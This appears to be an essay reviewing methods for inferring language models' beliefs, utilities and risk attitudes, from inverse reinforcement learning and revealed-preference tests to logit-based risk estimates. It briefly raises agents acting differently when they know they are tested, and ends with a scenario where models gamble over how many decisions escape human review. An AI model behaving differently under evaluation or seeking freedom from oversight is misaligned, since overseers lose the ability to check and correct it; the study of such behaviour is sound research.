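These results assume that agents discount exponentially, so that each extra period of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion. Behavioral scientists think people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t periods away might get a weight of 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent wants to join and exercise. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

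Such an agent's behavior depends on how it handles the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its plan and exercises, a naive one joins but then goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins because it foresees that it would go home. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment, even knowing such an agent's complete policy doesn't determine its reward function precisely enough to work out what it should do if it discounted exponentially. The inferred reward may therefore reproduce the agent's behavior but be the wrong one to use for advising it.

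### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Skalse and Abate assume that the researcher knows how the agent discounts future rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume nothing about how the agent gets from its goal to its behavior, a process they call the *planner*. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it includes any biases and false beliefs the agent may have. The researcher sees the whole policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

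Consider a trader in the laboratory market described earlier, where a share with 15 dividends to come has a fundamental value of $3.60. The trader keeps selling such shares for $3.00. Here are four explanations:

| Planner | Reward | Score for keeping | Score for selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | Losing money | −3.60 | −3.00 |
| Picks the lowest score | Making money | 3.60 | 3.00 |
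| Always sells, whatever the reward | None | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the highest score, but counts only 12 of the 15 dividends | Making money | 2.88 | 3.00 |

All four traders sell. The first is competent and wants to lose money, the second wants to make money but reliably does the opposite of what would help, the third has no goal, and the fourth wants to make money and has made a mistake. Most people would favor the fourth explanation.

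More observations can rule out particular rows, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose the trader also sells when a buyer offers $4.20. The first two explanations then fail, because both imply that the trader would keep the share. But we can replace the first with a trader that gets a point for every sale, and the second with one that loses a point for every sale and picks the action with the lowest score. We can construct such explanations for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy if paired with a suitable planner.

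The fourth explanation also has an exact opposite, in which the trader's goal is to lose money and its planner reverses the sign of any reward it receives before proceeding as in the fourth row. The two reversals cancel, so this trader behaves identically to the one in the fourth row in every possible situation. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to improve the trader, because better arithmetic would help the trader in the fourth row make money, while better planning would help its opposite lose more.

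Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue in steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward for following the policy.
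3. These strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the signs in the true pair also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help identify the agent's goals. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an explanation can combine a planner that ignores the reward in some situations with a reward for following the policy in the others.

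Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the strange ones. Their reasons are that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to tell. These reasons are not very strong. If complicated behavior comes from a certain planner and reward, that pair may be the shortest description of the behavior. And physicists could replace their laws with a list of everything that happens, yet most still think simplicity is a good guide to the laws.

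The fourth step doesn't depend on this conjecture. The true pair may be a few symbols shorter than its opposite, but even that can depend on the programming language. Such a small difference is weak evidence of whether a trading agent is trying to make its customer money or lose it.

### Breaking the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People rely on them whenever they judge that someone has made a mistake, and they often agree on such judgments.

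A common assumption is that agents usually choose well and make random errors. This assumption is too strong for a trader that makes the same mistake every time, because the mistake will look like a preference. A more modest assumption is that an agent pursues its goal better when the problem is easier. A researcher could tell the trader that the remaining dividends are worth $3.60 on average and offer $3.00 again. If the trader now refuses, it probably wanted money and had miscounted. A trader that wants to lose money but plans worse once it knows the total would also refuse, but the more modest assumption lets us dismiss this possibility.

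Knowing how the agent computes its choices can also help decide between goals that explain its behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two opposite goals. She may want money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether it calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the same question applies to internal readouts from language models.

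### Recovering an agent's model of the world

Beliefs are easier to infer if the goal is known. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give an agent a variety of goals and use its behaviour to work out the probabilities of events in its environment.

Suppose we want to know how likely a certain kind of order is to go through. We tell a trading agent that it succeeds if it presses button A and at most k of its next 100 such orders go through, or if it presses button B and more than k go through. A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance. If it switches from B to A when k reaches about 70, the probability that an order goes through is about 70%. The agent's attitude to risk over money doesn't affect the answer, because the agent can only succeed or fail.

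Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a probability p recovered in this way is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ means that the agent achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of up to 101 steps, and 0.7 points for goals of up to 10,001 steps. So an agent that is good at long tasks must have learned a lot about how its environment works, and its choices reveal what it has learned. By contrast, nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate outcomes.

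The proof assumes that the environment has fixed probabilities and a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another. It also assumes that the agent sees its situation fully and does not choose at random. Financial markets satisfy few of these conditions. The proof also requires the agent to be competent at every goal, but this may matter less. In a simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

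*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, as language models usually do, if their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between A and B, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of their situation, but notes that the proof relies on goals without time limits and might fail if speed mattered.

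These theorems recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a version closer to measuring belief. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model, even where it is wrong. This version requires less consistency than Savage's theorem, but the researcher must know that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. An agent with another goal might press A or B for reasons unrelated to the probabilities. More generally, an agent that knows it is being tested could act as a different agent would.

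## Testing whether a model's choices fit any belief and utility

Armstrong and Mindermann could explain any behavior because they let the reward depend on anything, including the act of selling. Economists usually restrict what utility can depend on. If it may depend only on what the agent ends up with, some sets of choices fit no utility function, and a researcher can test for this before trying to estimate one. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes three such tests for language models, covering stated probabilities, purchases, and bets whose explanation needs both a belief and a utility function. Each test comes with a theorem that the model's answers pass exactly when an explanation of the required form exists. The tests require only the model's responses to made-up problems, with no answer key or human ratings.

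### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Suppose a model puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the probability of no rain at 0.5. If it will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell it two tickets for a total of $1.10, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that an agent can be Dutch-booked exactly when no probability distribution matches its prices.

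The inconsistency can be harder to spot with more events. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to event A, 0.6 to event B and 0.2 to both happening. The bettor sells it tickets on A and on B for $1.30, buys from it a ticket on both for 20 cents, and again comes out at least 10 cents ahead. Andrews finds the best Dutch book with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly:

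choose stakes b₁, …, bₙ to maximize the smallest value, over all outcomes ω, of Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and 1ᵢ(ω) equals 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. A negative stake means the bettor sells the ticket. The solution is the profit the bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. In the rain example, the best stakes are −0.5 on each event and the profit is 0.05, which is half of the 10 cents because the limit on stakes allows only half a ticket on each event.

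Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a related measure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked language models to forecast news events and prediction-market questions, one at a time, and checked ten logical relations between the answers. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that starts from the model's forecasts and adjusts its prices by a logarithmic rule. This rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed the check between an event and its opposite on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions.

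More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. One rule is that the probability of A and B together must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything. Accuracy may improve consistency more than the reverse. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts and found that it violated these rules less often, although they had not trained it to be consistent.

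An agent's betting prices can be coherent without matching its beliefs. Risk-neutral probabilities add up to one, so an agent that prices small bets by them is safe from a Dutch book even if its beliefs are different.

### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose good 1 costs $1 and good 2 costs $2, and an agent spends $5 on one unit of good 1 and two of good 2, written (1, 2). The prices then swap, and it spends $5 on (2, 1). Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $4, so the agent seems to prefer the one it bought. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each bundle above the other.

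The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, forbids cycles like this one. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that in a longer cycle, the agent buys each bundle when it could have afforded the next, and at least once the next bundle was strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them.

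Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly an agent fails, the *critical cost efficiency index*. The researcher counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and looks for the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle costs four fifths of the budget, so the index is 0.8. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the agent. A trader who bought each bundle when it cost $4 and sold it to the agent when it cost $5 would make $2.

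Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the GARP test on GPT-3.5. In each run the model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The pair of goods was claims on two uncertain outcomes, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The average index over 100 runs was between 0.997 and 0.999 for each pair, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks. Depending on the goods, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs contained no violations.

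However, the result depended on how the researchers presented the prices. The main version gave the number of units that one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points that one unit cost, which left the available choices unchanged, the index fell to 0.901 for the uncertain claims and 0.698 for payments to the model and a stranger. Asking the model to pick from 11 listed options reduced the index for uncertain claims to 0.843. People's scores also fell, but by less.

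Wang and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000, and listing the options no longer significantly affected their scores. Listing the options still reduced the scores of two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Putting all 25 questions into one prompt also lowered the small models' scores, and Qwen's index for uncertain payoffs fell from 0.980 to 0.739.

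The evidence conflicts on whether personas affect how consistent a model's choices are. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas that varied gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and none significantly changed any model's index. But a 2025 paper by Wen, which Andrews cites, found that personas such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues also found that personas changed the models' choices in economic games. This is compatible with their first finding, because a persona can change what a model prefers without making its choices less consistent.

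### How hard the purchase test is to pass

A high score means little if almost any purchases would pass. For example, if one budget can buy everything another can and more, a purchase from each can't form a cycle. Researchers therefore check how often random choices fail. In the design of Chen and colleagues, 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP, so a model that answered at random would almost certainly have failed.

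A model could have passed this test by following a simple rule. An agent that ignores prices and spends half its points on each good always passes, because its purchases maximize ln x₁ + ln x₂. The estimates that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's choices imply that it did more than this, shifting its spending toward whichever claim was cheaper. But passing doesn't require much sophistication. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms' average choices between two foods contained no violations on seven budget lines.

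Tasks with more goods are harder. With two goods, any cycle includes a pair of purchases that directly contradict each other, but with three or more, there can be longer cycles without such a pair. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, applied the test to 154 people who had each chosen among three assets at 50 sets of prices. Only 20 passed, and the average index was 0.870. GPT-3.5's task was easier, so these results don't show that it is more rational than they are. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite evidence that the index is very sensitive to the design of the experiment, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different studies.

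### Bets that no single belief explains

An agent's probabilities may be coherent and its purchases consistent, but the two may not fit together. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found an exact test for whether one belief and one utility function can explain an agent's purchases of claims on uncertain outcomes. Suppose claims 1 and 2 cost $1 each, and the agent buys six of claim 1 and four of claim 2. Later the price of claim 2 rises to $2, and the agent buys three of claim 1 and five of claim 2. These purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because the agent could have afforded the second portfolio the first time, but the first portfolio would have cost $14 the second time, when the agent spent only $13.

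Yet no belief fits these choices unless the agent enjoys risk. When the claims cost the same, an agent that does not enjoy risk holds more of claim 1 only if it thinks outcome 1 is at least as likely as outcome 2. When claim 2 costs twice as much, it holds more of claim 2 only if it thinks outcome 2 is at least twice as likely as outcome 1, and it can't think both.

The general test applies the same reasoning to any number of purchases. When the agent has chosen its best portfolio, every outcome s satisfies

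p(s) × u′(x(s)) = λ × q(s),

where p(s) is the agent's belief, x(s) the number of claims it holds, q(s) their price and λ the utility of one more dollar to spend. The researcher makes a list of pairs of holdings, with the larger holding first in each pair. Every outcome, and every purchase, must appear in first place as often as in second place. For each pair, the researcher divides the price of the first claim by the price of the second, and then multiplies the results together. The beliefs and the λs cancel, which leaves a product of ratios of marginal utilities. No ratio can be above 1, because an extra dollar never adds more utility to a larger holding than to a smaller one. In the example, the pairs are 6 and 4 from the first purchase and 5 and 3 from the second. The product is (1/1) × (2/1) = 2, so the agent fails.

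Echenique and Saito proved that an agent passes every comparison of this kind exactly when some belief and some concave utility function explain its purchases. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) reviews this result and a version for known probabilities. Andrews adds a score based on a looser test, which treats two holdings as different only if the smaller is less than a fraction e of the larger. The score is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example it is 0.67, because 4 is two thirds of 6.

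Letting the agent value money more in one outcome doesn't explain these purchases, because the agent bought more of claim 2 and less of claim 1 after claim 2 became more expensive. Suppose instead that its second purchase was eight of claim 1 and nine of claim 2, at prices of $1 and $1.25. The purchases would still fail the standard test, but a state-dependent utility could explain them if extra money loses value faster in outcome 1. Echenique and Saito have a separate test that allows for state-dependent utility.

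Agents that don't rely on a single probability also fail the standard test. Under *maxmin expected utility*, an agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favorable one. Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to be cautious in this way when it faces real uncertainty.

People often fail the standard test of expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that most of their subjects' choices fit some utility function. The subjects responded to prices in the direction that expected utility theory predicts, but not by the amount it predicts. Maxmin expected utility explained no more of their choices than expected utility did.

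Andrews wrote in August 2026 that nobody appeared to have run this kind of test on a language model, and nobody seems to have done so since, though *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a methodological study from July 2026, uses language models' decisions as an illustration. Researchers may not need new data, because the purchases of uncertain claims that Chen and colleagues collected have the right form. When Chen and colleagues fitted a formula to these purchases, they found that GPT-3.5 gave the better of two equally likely payoffs a weight of 0.508, close to the 0.5 that expected utility theory requires, whereas people gave it 0.618. This result is encouraging but, unlike the result of an exact test, it depends on the formula.

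### Does coherence increase with scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences without budgets. They had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function fits. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

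Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Incoherent Values?*, arguing that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices and that coherent values should carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better, to make a ladder of seven steps. They had models compare every step of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement.

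On average, models met this standard in only 59.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The models did recognize the order of the steps, since they picked the better of two steps 97% of the time when they compared them directly. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family show how size and reasoning mattered:

| Model | Cases with no reversal, reasoning off | Cases with no reversal, reasoning on |
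|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, but the middle-sized model did best with or without it. Andrews cites a similar finding from 2026 by Tak and colleagues, whose models followed the axioms of expected utility substantially better when they reasoned for longer.

Ajayi and colleagues set a standard that is very strict in one respect. If a model chooses the ladder's outcome just one time fewer in 20 trials, at a single step, they count it as a failure. Such a drop need not create a cycle, and the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows for it. In that model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, so an outcome with a higher average but more variation can be chosen less often. The AI models did well on a looser measure. For about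 95% of ladders, the steps helped to predict choices left out of the fitting.

In another respect, the standard is too easy, because a model that always rejected the ladder's outcome would never show a reversal and would score 100%. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its choices also changed notably little from step to step. Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores but reduced the share of cases with a statistically significant trend, from 77% to 66% for the largest model. Reasoning may therefore have raised scores partly by making the models respond less to the steps, rather than more consistently.

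The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues compared models over a wide range of ability and found many more cycles in the weak ones. Ajayi and colleagues found that a model with few cycles among fixed outcomes does not always respond in an orderly way when the outcomes change. Their evidence that size doesn't help is more limited, because it comes mainly from three models in one family, and OpenAI may have trained the smaller ones to imitate larger ones.

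### What a pass leaves open

Suppose that the agent had bought three of claim 1 and five of claim 2 when the prices were $2 and $1, instead of $1 and $2. This purchase and its first one would together pass the test of Echenique and Saito. The first purchase still implies that outcome 1 is at least as likely as outcome 2, and the second now implies that it is at most twice as likely. Any probability for outcome 1 from 50% to 67% fits both purchases, given a suitable utility function. More purchases could narrow the range, so besides checking whether a belief exists, the test can be a first step toward estimating it.

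The test also cannot distinguish a strong belief from state-dependent utility. An agent that spends its whole budget, at every price, on claims that pay if one company survives will pass whether it is confident the company will survive or values money much more if it does.

Passing the test also doesn't show that an agent's goals are good. When agents divide money between themselves and a stranger, a completely selfish agent and a completely generous one are both consistent. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference that is disturbing but coherent.

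Andrews suggests that developers could also use the scores to penalize models for inconsistent answers during training. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that such a penalty might affect training in unexpected ways. The penalty would also make the tests less informative, because a model trained to pass may have learned only how to answer this type of question. Passing without such training is some evidence that a model's choices have a common source.

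### Whether the choices belong to one agent

All three tests assume that the answers come from one decision-maker. The purchases of (1, 2) and (2, 1) that formed a cycle would not be inconsistent if one came from a person who liked good 2 and the other from a person who liked good 1. If a researcher combines a model's choices under two personas, a violation may show only that the personas have different tastes. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, and doubts that probabilities should agree across roles. But if a model in one role gives inconsistent answers to two descriptions of the same problem, Andrews counts this as a real violation.

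This is a sensible rule for anyone worried about exploitation, because a trader who wants to take a model's money can easily reword an offer. But the line between a role and a wording is less clear for a model than for a person, because both are text in the prompt. The way Chen and colleagues expressed prices affected consistency more than any persona Wang and colleagues tried.

A model's choices might also resemble those of several people even when its prompt contains no persona. With reasoning off, the models in the ladder experiment avoided reversals in 68% of cases about life and species but only 38% of cases about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the two categories contained only four and three ladders, respectively.

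Conversely, a model may look more consistent than it is because it can see its earlier answers. In their main condition, Wang and colleagues kept the preceding dialogue in the prompt, so a model could match each purchase to earlier ones. Asking each question in a fresh context window would show whether the same preferences reappear without that help. Even if they do, they might apply to only one kind of decision. People's attitudes to risk differ between domains, as Buchanan and Foster note, so a utility function that explains a model's portfolios may not explain its medical decisions.

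## Estimating risk attitudes from lotteries and portfolios

A researcher who tells an agent the probabilities and asks it to choose can study its attitude to risk without having to infer its beliefs. Most language models give usable answers, but the answers depend a lot on whether the question looks like a math problem, an investment or a request for advice.

### Price lists

The standard tool is a *multiple price list*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between the same gamble and a sure payment that rises from row to row. Suppose the gamble pays $20 with 50% probability and nothing otherwise. Someone who takes the gamble when the sure payment is $8, but takes the payment when it is $9, has a certainty equivalent between $8 and $9. Researchers often use the midpoint, $8.50, which is 15% below the gamble's average payoff of $10. People usually see the whole list at once and pick the row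 where they switch, but researchers can ask a language model about each row separately, many times.

An agent that cares only about its average payoff prefers the gamble to a sure $9 and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure $10. If it breaks the tie by taking the sure payment, its midpoint is $9.50, which wrongly makes it look slightly cautious.

Choices over small stakes provide little evidence about risk attitudes. Someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in savings should value a 50% chance of winning $20 at about $9.995, just under its expected value of $10, because winning $20 would hardly change their wealth. Expected utility theory therefore predicts that almost anyone with savings will be close to risk-neutral over small sums, including people who would be very cautious with large ones.

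### Portfolio menus

Buchanan and Foster instead offer a model two portfolios and state the expected return and standard deviation of each. The standard deviation measures how widely the returns spread around their average. They assume that a portfolio's expected utility is

V = μ − β × R, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the agent's risk aversion. An agent with a β of zero looks only at the expected return.

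Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a second has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. The first offers 4 more percentage points of return, but its R is 1,000 instead of 136. An agent prefers the first if β is below 4/864, or about 0.0046. Each choice puts an upper or lower limit on β, and choices from many menus narrow the range.

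This quadratic utility function ignores rare crashes unless they change the average or the variance. It also oddly implies that extra money eventually lowers utility. If β is 0.01, utility falls once the return passes 50%. The formula is best treated as an approximation for ordinary returns.

### From logits to a risk parameter

People offered the same options twice don't always choose the same one. Economists often explain this with a *random utility model*, in which a random shock raises or lowers each option's utility and the person picks the option with the highest total. In a version that Daniel McFadden published in 1972, the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(utility/τ), where τ is the size of the shocks.

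The same formula turns a language model's logits into token probabilities, with temperature as τ. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token from these probabilities is exactly equivalent to adding Gumbel shocks to the logits and taking the largest total.

The match holds for any text a model produces, including the next word of a nursery rhyme, so it doesn't show that logits measure what a model wants. That takes a further assumption, which is that each option's logit equals its utility times a constant κ, plus an amount that is the same for every option in the prompt. Subtracting one logit from the other removes the shared amount and leaves

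logit gap = κ × (difference in μ) − κβ × (difference in R).

Regressing the logit gaps on the differences in return and in R gives a slope for each. The slope on return is κ, and β is minus the slope on R divided by κ. For the open-weight model Qwen 3 8B, the estimates imply that each additional percentage point of return widens the gap by about 0.31 and each additional unit of R narrows it by about 0.00095, so β is about 0.0031.

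If the riskier portfolio in every menu offered the same extra return per unit of R, the regression couldn't separate the two slopes. Buchanan and Foster therefore picked menus in which return and risk vary as independently as possible, and left out those in which one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk.

They also corrected for bias toward a particular label by showing every menu twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Suppose the logit for A is 3 higher than the logit for B when A is the safer portfolio, but 1 lower when B is the safer portfolio. The model's preference for the safer portfolio is half the difference between 3 and −1, which is 2, and its bias toward the label A is their average, which is 1.

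For the five proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the slopes from repeated answers to each menu using maximum likelihood, which finds the slopes that make the observed choices most probable. κ can't be estimated from choices alone unless the temperature is known. A model with a κ of 0.4 at a temperature of 1 picks an option that is better by one unit of utility 60% of the time, and so does a model with a κ of 0.8 at a temperature of 2. The estimate of β doesn't have this problem, because it is the ratio of the two slopes, and the temperature divides both and cancels.

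### Twelve cautious models

All twelve models came out risk averse. The table also scores them on three conditions for a stable preference, where 1 is a perfect score. The first is transitivity, which means that preferences don't form cycles. The second is choosing evenly between two identical portfolios. The third is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both.

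| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
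| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |

The differences in β are large. Taken literally, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 8B would exchange a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation for a sure return of about 7%. Ministral would exchange it for a sure loss of about 1%. No menu offered a sure return, so these figures extrapolate beyond the data.

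Every model also scored a perfect 1 for monotonicity, meaning it favored any portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. The low scores for identical options matter less, because a model loses nothing by always answering A when the portfolios are the same. Among the seven open-weight models, the label never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both counts. It determined 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that the model valued about equally.

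The scores for irrelevant alternatives are harder to dismiss, but they penalize models with large logit gaps. Gemma 4 has the lowest score (0.12) and the largest κ (1.48), and adding the third portfolio changed its odds between the first two by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score (0.92) and the smallest κ (0.04), and its odds changed by about 17%. Dividing the changes in log odds by κ converts them into percentage points of return, roughly 2 for Gemma and 4 for Llama. Llama may therefore be the less consistent of the two.

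These violations rarely change which portfolio a model ranks first, but they change how strongly the model prefers it. The estimate of β depends on that strength, because the regression assumes that a logit gap of 1 represents the same strength of preference in every prompt. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on the chosen menus but only 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random, though the estimates of β changed little.

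The estimates changed much more when Buchanan and Foster reworded the question. Listing the same figures in a compact format reduced the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk neutral, and reduced Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. The estimator can recover a risk attitude that researchers deliberately trained into a model, but a small model's default attitude may depend as much on the wording of the question as on the model.

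Requiring a one-token answer also prevents a model from reasoning first. When four of the small models explained their reasoning before answering, two became less risk averse and two became more so. In the main experiment, all twelve models answered immediately, although some, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, can reason at length before answering.

### Newer models and expected value

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, used price lists to compare fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a sure payment that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalents of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. We would expect 9.49 from an agent that compares average payoffs and takes the sure payment in a tie. The pattern was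 less regular for smaller models, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The models also became more stable. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 37 rewordings of the question and 31 added sentences that should have made no difference, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer. They also changed the order of the options and the format of the reply. Leaving aside the most extreme fifth of the wordings, none of these changes moved the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 by as much as 0.2 tokens. Those of Claude Opus 5 shifted by between 0.4 and 1.5 tokens.

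They attribute both trends to newer models more often calculating the expected value and picking the larger number, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. In support of this, older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning, and when they saw all the sure payments together, which makes the comparison easier.

Realistic scenarios complicate the explanation. In some, the bad outcome was less of something, such as revenue, and cautious models' answers changed considerably with the wording. In others, the bad outcome would lead to a bridge being closed or a bank being seized, and models were just as cautious but their answers hardly changed. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model's answers are stable when a single rule fits the situation, whether that rule is to maximize an average or never to risk a disaster.

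### A taste or a procedure?

Choices on the price list don't show whether an agent values every extra token equally or has no interest in tokens and treats the question as arithmetic, because both kinds of agent will choose the gamble with the higher average.

We can learn more by varying the quantity at stake. In one scenario, a model chose how many of its decisions it could make without human review. It could have a fixed number out of every 100, or take a 50-50 gamble between 80 and 10. When the fixed number was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. They made the same kind of calculation about many other quantities, so it is more likely that they were applying a procedure to whatever number the prompt contained than that they want as much freedom from oversight as they can get.

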